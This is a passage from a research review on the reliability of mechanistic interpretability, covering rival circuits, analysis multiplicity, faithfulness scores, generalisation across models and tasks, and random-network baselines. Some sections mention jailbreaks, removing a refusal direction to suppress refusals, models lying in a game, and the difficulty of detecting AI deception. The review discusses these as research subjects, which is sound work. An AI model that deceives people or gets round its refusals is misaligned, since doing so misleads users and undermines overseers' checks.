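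The other strategy starts from an algorithm and looks for it in the network. XOR can be computed as "a or b, but not both", or as "a without b, or b without a", and these have different intermediate results. To test an algorithm, researchers match each intermediate result to a group of neurons. They then change a result in the algorithm, make the corresponding change to the neurons, and check whether the algorithm and the network still give the same output. Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms on this network, and both passed perfectly, with 159 different ways of matching them to neurons.

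The second finding is more serious because its test intervenes on the network instead of only comparing outputs. But it is easy to read too much into the counts. A circuit that works perfectly still works if we add a neuron that has no effect on the answer, so many of the 85 circuits may be minor variants of each other. Some explanations could also be true together, since a network can compute the same intermediate result in two places. XOR also has only four combinations of inputs, so an explanation has very little behaviour to match.

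When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 under the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 under the second. No network had exactly one interpreted circuit. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 perfect circuits. Training a network to compute several logic functions at once reduced the number of explanations, though with no clear further reduction beyond four functions. This suggests that training a network on more tasks leaves less room for alternative explanations, but large language models differ from these networks in so many ways that it's hard to say whether size or the number of tasks would have the larger effect.

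Méloux and colleagues leave open whether we need a unique explanation. If an explanation only has to predict or control a network, several can be equally good. Control can require more than finding one of them, though, because deleting a circuit won't disable a behaviour that the rest of the network can still produce. If we want to understand the network, they think the current standards are too weak. Preferring the simplest explanation isn't enough, because it would mean rejecting a completely different account for using one more neuron. They suggest stricter standards, under which an explanation must account for all of the network's states and justify whatever it leaves out. They also allow that a unique explanation may be impossible to find. In classical mechanics, for example, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions.

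### Rival circuits in GPT-2

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for different circuits in GPT-2 that could each do the task of choosing the right name. They trained a program to select a small set of connections that could do the task with all the others set to zero, then ran it again with a penalty for reusing connections from the first set. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, yet both ranked the right name above the wrong one on every prompt. They then repeated the search to get 20 circuits, which averaged 99.6% accuracy but had only 11 connections common to all of them.

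Chen and colleagues still think circuits are meaningful, but as examples of many mechanisms that can do the task. They also say that these mechanisms are all active when the model runs normally, which their own results make doubtful. After they deleted the first circuit and kept everything else, the network chose the right name only 46% of the time, even though 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections were still in place. Perhaps the 96 shared connections are essential, or perhaps the second circuit works only when the rest of the network is switched off. Either way, the intact network may not have two independent ways to find the name. The experiment shows that a circuit's perfect accuracy in isolation isn't enough to identify the connections the network relies on.

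### 15,840 ways to run one analysis

Chen and colleagues deliberately made their circuits different, whereas Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, asked how much circuits differ when analysts make different reasonable choices. The study used GPT-2 small and the same name task, and Mahale fixed the analysis plan before running the main experiment. The study varied seven choices, including the search method, the type of ablation, the score and the threshold for accepting a circuit. Every option came from a published implementation.

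One search method crashed every time, which left 15,840 combinations of settings. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the threshold and 8,279 (52.3%) did not. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement of whether the behaviour depends mainly on early, middle or late layers, and whether the circuit is sparse, moderate or distributed.

The main result is the chance that two settings lead to different statements:

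*F* = 1 − (the sum over statements of *n*(*n* − 1)) / (*N*(*N* − 1))

where *n* is the number of settings that gave a particular statement and *N* is the total. It came to 73.2%. The most it could have been, with nine different statements, was about 89%. The most common statement, from 41.1% of the settings, was that the behaviour depends on early layers and is distributed. The next, from 28.5%, was that it depends on late layers and is sparse. The median overlap between two circuits was 4%, counting shared connections as a share of all the connections in either.

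Much of this disagreement comes from circuit size. About a third of the circuits had 10 connections, and more than a quarter had 10,000. A circuit of 10 connections can't overlap by more than 0.1% with one of 10,000, and such pairs make up nearly a fifth of all pairs. So the 4% figure exaggerates how much circuits of similar size differ. Mahale's more careful comparison removes size from the statement and covers only circuits with the same number of connections. The statements then name different layers in 27.1% of pairs. This is much lower than 73.2%, but still too high for anyone who wants to know where in the model a behaviour comes from.

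Some of the circuits were also poor. Those with 10 connections were right only about 51% of the time, no better than guessing between two names. Their disagreement isn't surprising, and most researchers wouldn't accept them as explanations. But among circuits with 2,000 connections, 57% of pairs also gave different full statements.

Discarding settings also left the results weighted toward one of the four scores. That score lost only 13 of its 3,960 settings while another lost 3,083, so it accounts for just over half of the surviving results. The study tested only one small model on one task. Mahale has planned a replication on Pythia-160m but had not run it when the paper appeared.

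The circuits carry some information. At equal size, their full statements differed in 27.5% of pairs, compared with 42.3% for random sets of connections. But being more consistent than random selection is a low standard for an explanation.

### A test for regulatory filings

Mahale's statements are modelled on the documents that the EU's AI Act requires from providers of high-risk systems. These documents must describe "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms". If a provider's description depends on settings that another competent analyst would have chosen differently, a regulator can't rely on it.

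Mahale proposes a criterion for deciding when a statement is fit to file. The provider lists all the settings that a competent analyst could defend, publishes the program that turns circuits into statements, and runs everything. The evidence passes if

*π* ≥ 1 − *α*

where *π* is the share of settings that give the most common statement and *α* is the disagreement that the regulator will tolerate. In the GPT-2 study *π* was 41.1%, so the evidence would fail even if the regulator accepted 20% disagreement. The vaguest statement Mahale tried had only two possible versions, and the more common one still reached only 72.9%.

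An advantage of this criterion is that a regulator could apply it without deciding which settings are correct. But agreement doesn't make a statement true. In Mahale's study, random sets of 1,000 or more connections always gave the same statement because they touched every component in the model, so they would pass with a perfect score. A provider could also pass by filing a very vague statement or listing few settings. The criterion is more useful for rejecting evidence than for accepting it, and would need at least a comparison with random circuits.

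### Unstable results and ambiguous evidence

The way researchers compare circuits can also make them appear to agree. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained transformers to predict the next step of simple logical proofs. They compared an ordinary network with one in which training had forced 75% of the weights to zero. The ten most important attention heads in each had an overlap score of 0.666, about the same as two lists of ten with eight heads in common. But many heads had tied importance scores, and the software broke ties in numerical order. When Sheng and Fu broke ties at random, the overlap fell to 0.028, though the circuits and importance scores were unchanged.

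Other claims in the study held up. Sheng and Fu ranked several training conditions by the share of the network their circuits used, and the ranking stayed the same when they repeated the extraction or represented attention heads differently. They also ablated the components that appeared in the sparse network's circuits for multi-rule proofs but not in its circuits for single-rule proofs. Accuracy on the multi-rule proofs fell from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94%, depending on the task, while accuracy on the single-rule proofs stayed above 99%. So a method that does not reliably identify which heads matter can still support broader claims. Sheng and Fu recommend that researchers report their extraction and tie-breaking rules and compare overlaps with a random baseline.

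Unstable results don't prove that an explanation is unidentifiable. Instability may come from small samples or crude approximations, while non-identifiability would remain even with unlimited data, as Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*. They extracted circuits from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct for a task in which the model must complete a year so that it is later than one in the prompt. Six of the seven versions of the method they tried gave circuits with nearly the same error rate, 19% or 20%, but the overlap between these circuits and the most typical one ranged from 0.086 to 1. Differences in circuit size explain part of this range, but the error rates gave almost no reason to choose one circuit over another.

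In Mahale's study, fixing the sample of prompts reduced the rate of differing statements by less than a tenth of a percentage point, while fixing the score reduced it by about 14 points. So collecting more prompts of the same kind probably wouldn't settle the disagreement. Analysts would need a reason to think some methods are better than others.

### One mechanism in different guises?

Different circuits may reflect the same mechanism. If a network can send the same information along several equivalent routes, one search might keep one route and the next search might keep another.

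Bayat Makou and colleagues found this in a copying task. Each prompt has five words, then a sixth, then ten unrelated words, then the first five again, and the model should continue with the sixth. They used words from four frequency bands, plus a mix of all four, and extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models. In the largest model, pairs of circuits from the same band overlapped by only 0.385 on average. But the connections that ACDC had selected for just one band gave 81% to 97% as much improvement on the other bands. In all but the smallest model, the connections that appeared for at least three of the five kinds of prompt performed nearly as well as a full circuit.

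They also checked that their tests could detect a real difference. They trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and give a memorised answer after another, and the tests told the two mechanisms apart. This makes it much more likely that the copying circuits were versions of one mechanism, at least at the level of whole components.

The same isn't true of every task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compares circuits for 136 pairs of variants of the same task. In 86 pairs, only one of the two circuits worked on the other variant. In some pairs neither did, and the name task produced such pairs in all three models. A one-way result could mean that one mechanism includes the other, but a failure in both directions is hard to explain if the two circuits are the same mechanism.

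Mahale considers the "one mechanism" objection to be the strongest against the GPT-2 study, and answers it by checking whether circuits are right on the same prompts. They agreed on 60% of prompts. But two circuits that are each right 60% of the time will agree on 52% of prompts even if their errors are unrelated. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

*κ* = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

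The agreement score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. Mahale's circuits scored 0.015 and stayed below 0.05 at every size. Mahale concludes that the circuits are not interchangeable.

The correction also weakens one of Bayat Makou and colleagues' arguments for a shared mechanism. They report that pairs of circuits agreed on 78% to 93% of examples in the four larger models. Their circuits for those models averaged 88% to 96% accuracy, so circuits with unrelated errors would agree on about 79% to 92% of examples. The improvements that carried over from one band to another are better evidence.

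Mahale's kappa doesn't settle the matter either, because two circuits could share the mechanism behind most of their right answers and still fail on different prompts if each leaves out different supporting connections. A more informative test would run the circuits from one group of settings under the conditions of another, as Bayat Makou and colleagues did with frequency bands.

Even where the objection succeeds, it changes what a researcher can claim. If many circuits carry out the same copying procedure, the procedure may be the explanation, but no particular list of connections is. The objection is also little help to a provider who reports in a filing that a behaviour depends on early layers when another analyst reports that it depends on late layers.

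### When the worse circuit gets the better score

Geng and colleagues tested whether analysts who disagree can settle the matter by choosing the circuit with the higher faithfulness score. They compared pairs of circuits of equal size, scoring each with the KL formula on 100 prompts. On 100 other prompts, they checked how often each circuit gave the same answer as the intact network, whether or not that answer was correct. For the year-completion task, they counted valid answers instead. A pair is misranked if the circuit with the higher score does worse on the second check.

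On four tasks in pretrained language models, this happened in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs when ablation used signals from other prompts, and in 37.6% to 44.1% when it used zeros, depending on which of four search methods had produced the circuits. Choosing at random would get about half of the pairs wrong, so the score is still useful when ablating with signals from other prompts but not much use when ablating with zeros.

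In the misranked pairs with signals from other prompts, the circuit with the higher score did worse by only 0.9 to 2 percentage points on average. With 100 test prompts, some of these differences might disappear or reverse on a new set. The two measures also capture different things, as Geng and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose the network gives the right answer, "Mary", 52% and "John" 48%. A circuit that gives them 48% and 52% gets an almost perfect KL score but the wrong answer, while one that gives them 90% and 10% gets the right answer but a much worse score. But scores based on how far the right answer leads had similar misranking rates, so the KL formula can't be the only cause.

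The most striking failures Geng and colleagues report come from an experiment without any search method. They took ten circuits from InterpBench, a collection of small, partly synthetic transformers whose circuits are known in advance, and made rivals by swapping some of the connections for others. On one task, under ablation with zeros, the altered circuit scored higher than the known one in 71.7% of comparisons. In those cases, the altered circuits matched the network's answers 61 percentage points less often than the known ones, on average. When they used signals from other prompts instead of zeros, only 1.1% of the comparisons went wrong.

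### Context distortion

Geng and colleagues attribute these failures largely to what they call context distortion. The components in a circuit normally use some signals from the rest of the network, so ablation gives them inputs they would not otherwise receive. One circuit may perform better than another with these altered inputs for reasons unrelated to how the network normally works. Nainani and colleagues' isolated circuit, which did better than the whole network on prompts that repeated both names, is a similar case.

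To test this explanation, Geng and colleagues selected 100 misranked pairs that differed by at least half a percentage point and were ranked wrongly on both sets of prompts. They left the circuits unchanged but restored the signals at some of the connections outside them to those the intact network produces on the same prompt. They tried up to 50 selections of connections for each pair. In 96 pairs, at least one selection corrected the ranking, both on the prompts used to find it and on the other set.

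This is good evidence that the replacement signals contribute to misranking, but it doesn't show that they are the whole cause in 96% of cases. Fifty attempts give many chances to change a close ranking, and the same search might also overturn some correct rankings. The largest selections restored 80% of the eligible groups of connections, so those circuits were running in a nearly intact network. The 60 pairs in which a selection of about 5% was enough are more convincing.

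Restoring signals can't replace ablation as the test because, as Geng and colleagues point out, the restored signals may contain information that the circuit could not compute by itself. If we restore enough of the network, even a useless circuit will appear to work. Researchers need ablation to find out what a circuit can do without the rest of the network, but ablation also changes what the circuit does.

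### Reproduction as its own yardstick

Geng and colleagues count one circuit as better than another if it reproduces the network's answers more often on new prompts when everything outside the circuit is replaced by signals from other prompts. This is also a test of reproduction under ablation, and context distortion can affect it too. They acknowledge that a circuit could pass it without recovering the mechanism. Their misranking rates therefore show how often one measure of reproduction disagrees with another, not how often researchers choose the wrong mechanism.

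In InterpBench, the known circuits matched their networks' answers between 97.3% and 100% of the time. Circuits of the same size found by EAP-IG, a refinement of edge attribution patching, did better on average on nine of the ten tasks and equally well on the tenth. On one task they averaged 100%, compared with 97.8% for the known circuit. These circuits differ from the known ones, so someone choosing by match rate would often prefer them to the circuit that the benchmark gives as correct.

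## When does a result on test prompts bear on the phenomenon named in the claim?

Suppose researchers have found the right circuit and know exactly how GPT-2 small chooses a name on their test prompts. Those prompts cover a narrow range of sentences. In the version that Chen and colleagues used, every sentence has two people and one of eight objects, such as a ring, a bone or a kiss, which one person gives or wants to give to the other. To draw a conclusion about language models in general, the researchers also need to show that their finding holds for the whole capability and for other networks, and that the behaviour they studied is what people mean by the name they gave it. Any of these can be false even if the analysis is correct.

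### The causal ladder

Joshi and colleagues sort interpretability claims with the causal ladder, a scheme from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It has three rungs, each a kind of question:

- **Association:** does A go together with B?
- **Intervention:** does changing A change B?
- **Counterfactual:** in this particular case, would B have been different if A had been?

Evidence on one rung does not support a claim on a higher one. Joshi and colleagues illustrate this with refusal. Let *h* be the activations at some layer, and let *y* be 1 if the model refuses a request and 0 if it complies.

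On the lowest rung, researchers record *h* on many prompts and find that it predicts refusal:

*p*(*y* | *h*) ≠ *p*(*y*)

This justifies the claim that refusal can be decoded from this layer, but not the claim that the layer computes refusal or that the model represents refusal there. Perhaps an earlier layer detects that a request mentions weapons, and this affects both *h* and the refusal by separate routes.

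On the middle rung, researchers set the activations to a value of their choosing, *h̃*, let the rest of the network run, and compare the rate of refusal with the ordinary rate:

*p*(*y* | do(*h* := *h̃*)) compared with *p*(*y*)

The "do" means that the experimenters set the value instead of waiting for it to occur. If the rates differ, they can conclude that intervening here changes refusal under the conditions they tested. This doesn't establish that they have found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the intervention will work on new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals). The experiment that nearly eliminated refusals by removing one direction belongs on this rung.

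On the top rung, researchers take a single prompt, *x*₀, on which a jailbreak succeeded. They look for a change to the activations that would have made the model refuse:

*y*ₕ←ₕ̃(*x*₀) = 1

An answer licenses a claim about that run of the model and no other.

Joshi and colleagues think that ordinary activation patching doesn't establish counterfactuals, because these also require an account of what stays fixed when the activation changes. This seems too strict for claims about raw activations. A researcher can run the same prompt through the same weights with one change, and if the output involves no randomness, nothing else differs at the start. Claims in ordinary words are harder to test. Testing "The model would have refused if it had recognised the request as harmful" requires knowing which activations amount to recognising harm. Joshi and colleagues list the question of when patching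 gives a true counterfactual as open.

A result on a higher rung is stronger evidence about causes, but it doesn't support a wider conclusion. The refusal result on the top rung, for example, covers only one prompt. Researchers in causal inference call an effect transportable if they can justify applying it in a new setting, given how that setting differs from the original. If a direction makes a model more honest on one set of prompts, they would need reasons to expect the same effect on other kinds of prompt, in other models or after deployment.

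### What the wording implies

Joshi and colleagues list seven common gaps between what a claim implies and what the evidence supports. Applied to refusal, they look like this:

| Gap | What the researchers found | What the claim implies |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation to causation | A feature is active when the model refuses | The feature causes the refusal |
| Decodability to use | A probe predicts refusal from the activations | The model uses the information the probe reads |
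| Existence to uniqueness | A circuit produces refusals | No other circuit does |
| Sufficiency to necessity | Switching on a component makes the model refuse | The model can't refuse without it |
| Subspace to direction | One direction predicts refusal best | The model represents refusal along that direction alone |
| Low loss to identifiability | An autoencoder reconstructs the activations well | Its features are the model's real units |
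| Local sensitivity to global role | A component affects refusal on the tested prompts | It has the same role on all prompts |

Most of the gaps in the table concern the link to the network, and experiments on rival circuits and unused quantities show that these gaps exist. The gap between a subspace and a direction is less obvious. A concept may take up several dimensions of the activations, while a probe finds the one direction that best separates its training examples. Two probes trained on different data can therefore find different directions, each capturing part of the concept. The last gap matters most for the link to the phenomenon, because no amount of care with the tested prompts can close it.

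Joshi and colleagues ran a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers to estimate how often claims are worded more strongly than the evidence supports. Claude Opus 4.5 extracted the claims and assigned a rung to each claim's method and a rung to its wording. Of the 185 claims it could score, 53.5% had wording on a higher rung than the method. In 12.4% the difference was two rungs, as when researchers train a probe and report that the model "encodes" something.

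This figure depends heavily on how one reads ordinary phrases. The coding rules put "encodes" and "the circuit" on the top rung, though many researchers use "the circuit" to mean the one they found. The rules also counted a hedged claim the same as a confident one. Reclassifying 12 claims that rested only on such conventions reduced the share to 47%. Seven language models classified the same claims and agreed only moderately about the wording (0.56 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). Joshi and colleagues say nobody should cite the result as evidence that the findings are unreliable. The result does suggest that a policymaker who reads only a paper's summary could easily believe more than the paper shows.

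### From the tested prompts to the whole capability

Rai, Geva and Yao, in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, measured how well circuits carry over from one version of a task to another. They scored a circuit *C* in a network *G* by

*f* = (*m*(*C*) − *m*(∅)) / (*m*(*G*) − *m*(∅))

where *m* is the lead of the right answer over a wrong one and ∅ is the network with everything ablated. A circuit that matches the network scores 1, and one that does no better than the ablated network scores 0.

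One of their tasks was to remember which object is in which box. Each prompt lists eight objects and their boxes, then asks about one of them. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answers with 96% accuracy when the question is about the first object and 99% when it is about the seventh. The researchers found a separate circuit for each position in the list, keeping the top 5% of connections. The circuit for the first object scored 0.93 on new prompts about the first object, but only 0.27 on prompts about the eighth. The drop was larger for positions further apart. Circuits for neighbouring positions shared between 60% and 76% of their combined connections, while those for the first and eighth shared 41%.

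Someone who had studied only questions about the first object could have reported a good circuit for "tracking objects", but that circuit would have recovered about a quarter of the network's lead on questions about the last object. But when the task was to continue a repeated sequence, every circuit carried over to every other version in all three models tested. Across all tasks, 43 of 136 pairs of circuits carried over in both directions. Any loss larger than sampling noise counted as a failure, so some of the other 93 pairs may have failed by only a small margin.

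The same study includes versions of the name task with a third person, an extra sentence, a different order of names, or labels such as "Person X". In GPT-2 small, none of the seven pairs of circuits transferred in both directions. Some of these comparisons provide little evidence about the original capability, because GPT-2 small barely has it on the harder versions. Its accuracy was 61% with three people and 68% with the extra sentence, compared with 99% on the basic prompts.

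Another version uses the passive: "When Mary and John went to the shop, John was given a drink by". The right answer is still "Mary", but Mary is now the giver, not the indirect object. A circuit that works on both versions may be finding the name that occurs once rather than the indirect object. The original prompts can't distinguish the two, because in them the indirect object is always the name that occurs once.

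Rai and colleagues show that searching for circuits on a broader set of prompts isn't enough to solve this problem. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a circuit for addition scored −0.17 on the box task, and a circuit for the box task scored 0.12 on addition, so the model seems to do the two tasks in different ways. The researchers then mixed the two kinds of prompt in equal numbers and searched for one circuit. It scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, at least as well as the specialised circuits did on their own tasks. About 15% of its connections were also in the addition circuit only, 55% in the box circuit only, 28% in both and 2% in neither. A researcher who didn't know that the prompts were mixed could easily have taken this circuit for a single mechanism.

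Rai and colleagues therefore suggest sorting prompts by which connections matter for each, and looking for a circuit in each group. For the seven pairs of task versions whose circuits failed in both directions, the sorting put the two versions into different groups. For the remaining pairs, it did not give consistently more structured results than splitting the prompts at random. They treat the groups as hypotheses about where mechanisms differ, which seems right.

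Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) went further in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* and traced a circuit for each prompt by asking what made each attention head attend where it did. On the name task, GPT-2 small's circuits fell into groups that depended on the order of the names, while Pythia-160M's depended on smaller changes in wording. Across several languages, models reused many of the same components for the task but often passed different signals between them. So whether a circuit carries over from English to another language can depend on whether "circuit" means the heads or the information they exchange.

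### From one network to others

*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) concerns what we can infer from a finding about one network about networks nobody has examined. Psychologists who want to learn about people in general try to study a representative sample, but Trott points out that nobody knows what a representative sample of language models would be. It isn't even clear what it means for two networks to have the same circuit. Heads within a layer are numbered arbitrarily, so there is no reason to expect head 6 to do the same job in both.

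Trott proposes five respects in which mechanisms might correspond:

- **Functional:** both networks have components that do the same job.
- **Developmental:** the components appear at a similar point in training.
- **Positional:** they are in similar places, for example about halfway through the layers.
- **Relational:** they interact with other components in similar ways.
- **Configurational:** they correspond to similar regions or structures in the space of weights.

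Trott holds that only the functional kind is strictly necessary for saying that two circuits do the same thing. The other kinds can strengthen the case and show more precisely what two networks have in common.

Trott tested the developmental and positional kinds on "1-back" heads, which attend from each token to the one before it. The score for a head *h* on a text of *n* tokens is

*R*ₕ = (1/(*n* − 1)) × the sum, from *i* = 2 to *n*, of *A*ₕ(*i*, *i* − 1)

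where *A*ₕ(*i*, *i* − 1) is the share of attention that the head gives from token *i* to the previous token. A head that always looks one token back scores 1. Trott calculated the scores on ten English stories for Pythia models of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine random seeds each and 16 checkpoints from training.

Trott found that the timing of these heads was very regular, but their location varied. In all four sizes, strong 1-back attention appeared after roughly 1,000 training steps, or about 2 billion of the 300 billion training tokens. A single curve based only on the training step accounted for 95% of the variation in the highest score across all the networks. The average correlation between two networks' histories was 0.99 when they were the same size and 0.95 when they weren't. Larger models developed these heads slightly earlier, and their scores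 rose faster and peaked higher. Even among the smallest models, the strongest heads were in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others.

The correlations are less impressive than they look, since any two curves that start low and rise once at about the same time will be highly correlated. Trott also measured only where the heads attend, and acknowledges that this doesn't establish what they contribute to the model's predictions. 1-back attention is about the easiest case there could be, because attending to the previous token helps with almost any text. Trott chose it for that reason, since if findings don't generalise here, there is little hope for harder cases. In the name task, which is harder, the number of heads that carry the answer varies between training runs. Simple parts may recur reliably even where networks divide up a complex task differently.

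Trott considers the objection that automated tools will make generalisation unnecessary, because researchers can analyse each new network. Trott replies that they would still need a theory to describe how those networks resemble one another. For someone deciding whether to release a particular model, analysing that model is better than generalising from a different one. Generalisation matters more for models that nobody can examine yet, or whose weights are private.

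### From a small network to a deployed one

Researchers often use small networks because they can analyse them completely. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) studies the logic of the name task in transformers without MLPs. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) reports that one layer with two attention heads can solve a simplified version perfectly. The input is just a sequence such as John, Mary, Mary, with structural markers, and the answer is John.

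This is a how-possibly explanation, like Schelling's checkerboard. It shows that very little machinery is enough to find the name that occurs once, but not that GPT-2 small does it this way. There is reason to doubt that it does, since the 2022 circuit is far more elaborate. A network trained only on short lists of names never had to fit the task in alongside grammar, facts and everything else in ordinary text. Researchers can take a hypothesis from that network, but they then have to test it in GPT-2 small.

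Apart from the difference in size, deployed models have usually had further training to follow instructions, and people use them on long conversations and documents. The same change of prompt can also have different effects in different language models. On the name task, none of the seven circuit pairs carried over both ways in GPT-2 small, compared with one in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and two in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Barez and colleagues list generalisability among the field's open problems, along with whether its methods will transfer to networks that aren't transformers.

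### Does the label fit?

Researchers label a feature or direction partly based on the examples they compare. Joshi and colleagues describe a feature that someone labels "honesty" because it separates honest answers from dishonest ones. If the honest answers are also more formal, the feature may track formality, and researchers can't tell from those examples whether it tracks honesty or formality. Adding casual honest answers and formal dishonest ones would help separate the two.

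*The Secret Agenda* (2025) used automatically labelled features from a public set of sparse autoencoders to examine what happened inside models that lied in a game. Features with labels such as "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" were inactive in most examples of lying. Only one of the expected features, labelled as secrecy in interactions, was reliably active. This is probably because automatic labels summarise the texts on which a feature is active, and a feature that responds to stories about betrayal may have nothing to do with whether the model is lying.

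Definitions of which outputs count as deception also differ. *ASSERT* (2026), a method for auditing AI systems, defines deception as "material conversational misrepresentation", meaning that the system conveys something important that is unreliable when checked against the facts supplied for the audit. The definition leaves out intent because a transcript can't establish it. The rubric in *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) instead lists ten innocent explanations for the judge to consider, including ordinary error and open fiction, and the judge applies the label only if the evidence clearly favours deception. A model that confidently states the wrong dose of a medicine by mistake would seem to be deceptive on the first definition but not on the second. An auditor who wants to protect patients may reasonably use the first. But a circuit that explains those outputs might explain errors of memory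 and not how models mislead people on purpose.

Careful definitions help people agree. For *DECOR* (2026), two experts independently labelled each of 600 scenarios, looking for invented facts, concealed risks and evasive wording. They agreed on 96.7% of the model's responses about the economy but only 78.3% of those about education, which gave scores of 0.93 and 0.55 after correcting for chance. Even the higher score shows only that the experts applied the definition in the same way. Two people could agree perfectly about which statements are false without knowing whether the model was trying to mislead anyone.

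Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers don't yet have the examples they need to test a detector for strategic deception, because they can't confidently label enough cases as deceptive or honest. Smith et al. consider several workarounds and judge them valuable but insufficient on their own. The same problem affects anyone who wants to find a circuit for deception, since the search starts from labelled examples. Refusal is much easier to label, because anyone can read the whole reply and check whether the model helped.

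### Language models as models of human language

Some researchers hope to learn about human language by studying language models. Their target is outside the network, so link uncertainty here has the meaning Sullivan gave it. In *Modelling Language*, Grindrod (2024) applies the term to this case and sets out both sides of the dispute.

The computational linguist Marco Baroni and the cognitive scientist Steven Piantadosi argue that language models can serve as linguistic theories. The models' next-word probabilities help predict how surprising people find a word, and their activations help predict brain responses to text. Some network designs also learn language much better than others, which Baroni and Piantadosi take as a clue to how people process it.

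Their opponents reply that the models learn completely differently from children. GPT-3 trained on about 500 billion tokens, far more than any child hears. Noam Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull hold that children are born with restrictions on which languages they can learn. If so, a language model could learn a language that no child could. The philosopher Gabe Dupre adds that the models learn from performance, what people actually say, while linguists want to explain competence, the knowledge behind it. The two can differ a lot. People often say sentences like "Had lunch at Franky's earlier", but some linguists treat sentences without a subject as learned exceptions to English grammar.

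These arguments count strongly against assuming that a language model works like a speaker's mind, but they don't rule out particular similarities. The argument about impossible languages also depends on how easily models learn such languages, which researchers can test.

Grindrod largely accepts the objections but proposes a different target. A language is also something public, a set of conventions that a community shares. Conventions must show up in what people say and write, and a language model learns from an enormous record of that. On this view, the model is a stand-in for the public language, and linguists still have to build the theory. They also have to specify what the model is supposed to represent. Grindrod borrows four requirements from the philosopher Michael Weisberg:

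- an assignment, saying which parts of the model stand for which parts of the target
- a scope, saying which aspects of the target the model covers
- a standard for how closely the outputs must match
- a standard for how closely the internal workings must match

Without evidence for the link, nobody can fill these in.

In a "filler-gap" construction such as "What did Mary buy?", "what" comes first but is understood as the thing bought. The same relation occurs in "the book that Mary bought". Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, swapped parts of a model's internal representations between sentences and found that language models process several of these constructions in similar ways. *Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026) summarises their result for Pythia-6.9B as a shared representation across seven constructions.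 Common constructions, such as questions, influenced rare ones, such as "That book, Mary bought", more than the reverse. The effects were stronger when the two sentences' subjects were both animate or both inanimate.

Boguraev and colleagues make the limited argument that such findings could motivate changes to linguistic theory. Their interventions are evidence about the models. Before a circuit explains anything about speakers, researchers would have to show that people respond to these constructions as the model does, including where it has difficulty, and that something in how people process sentences corresponds to the shared representation. They would also need some reason to think that the resemblance extends beyond the text to how people produce it, because a model trained on what people write will reproduce many of their habits however it works inside.

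Only studies of people can provide this evidence, as Clark's surveys did for Schelling's model. Psychologists could test, for example, whether reading one filler-gap sentence makes the next one easier to understand, and whether questions help with rare constructions more than rare constructions help with questions. Boguraev and colleagues could still be right about the models if neither effect appeared. Finding both would make the model a better candidate, but any learner that hears questions more often might show the same asymmetry. *Filling in the Mechanisms* addresses part of this problem by studying how models learn the constructions under constraints based on human development.

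If the claim is about a public language, researchers don't need to show that the model works like a mind. But they face another objection, which Grindrod attributes to Csaba Veres among others, that the models represent only the text they were trained on. Grindrod replies that a model which merely reproduced its training text would do badly on new material. Developers test for this, and they also train models further on other tasks and on human feedback. This is a good answer to the charge that the models are just compressed copies of their training text, but it is less convincing as evidence that they represent English, because human feedback may teach a model what raters like as well as how a community speaks.

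The assignment is also harder to establish than Grindrod suggests. Part of Grindrod's evidence is that researchers can extract the grammatical relations between words from a model's activations. On Joshi and colleagues' ladder that is an association, and networks can contain information they never use. Boguraev and colleagues' interventions are better evidence because they change what the model does. To connect the result to English, linguists would need to look for the same patterns in speech and in communities whose writing makes up little of the training text.

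## What evidence would show that an analysis explains its target?

Evidence supports an explanation only if it would probably have come out differently under a rival explanation. Most tests rule out only one or two rivals, so the right test depends on which rivals are still plausible.

### Could a random network give the same result?

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis checked many places in the salmon's brain without correcting for the number of checks, and found some where the signal seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), many interpretability methods have a similar problem because they return plausible explanations even for networks with random weights.

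The paper proposes running the same method on the trained network and on *B* copies with randomised weights, then calculating

*p* = (1 + the number of random copies that score at least as well) / (*B* + 1)

If none of 100 random copies matches the trained network, *p* is 1/101, or about 0.01.

The paper applies this to probes on BERT, an early language model. Probes for whether a film review was positive beat guessing at every layer, but the test could not distinguish the trained network from the random copies at any layer. Probes for parts of speech passed the test only in the middle layers. A third experiment probed Pythia-160m for the latitude and longitude of places. Here the random copies kept the trained embeddings, which are the activations each token starts with. The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45. Random layers reduced this to 0.38. The trained layers did better than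 the random ones, and the difference was clear by the end of the network. So the network does build some representation of location in its layers, but much of what the probe finds was already in the embeddings.

In the first result, random layers still pass on which words a review contains, and words like "awful" are often enough to classify it. The probe's accuracy is therefore no evidence that training built anything more, though BERT may still represent sentiment. Other controls, such as shuffled labels or partly trained networks, rule out other rival explanations.

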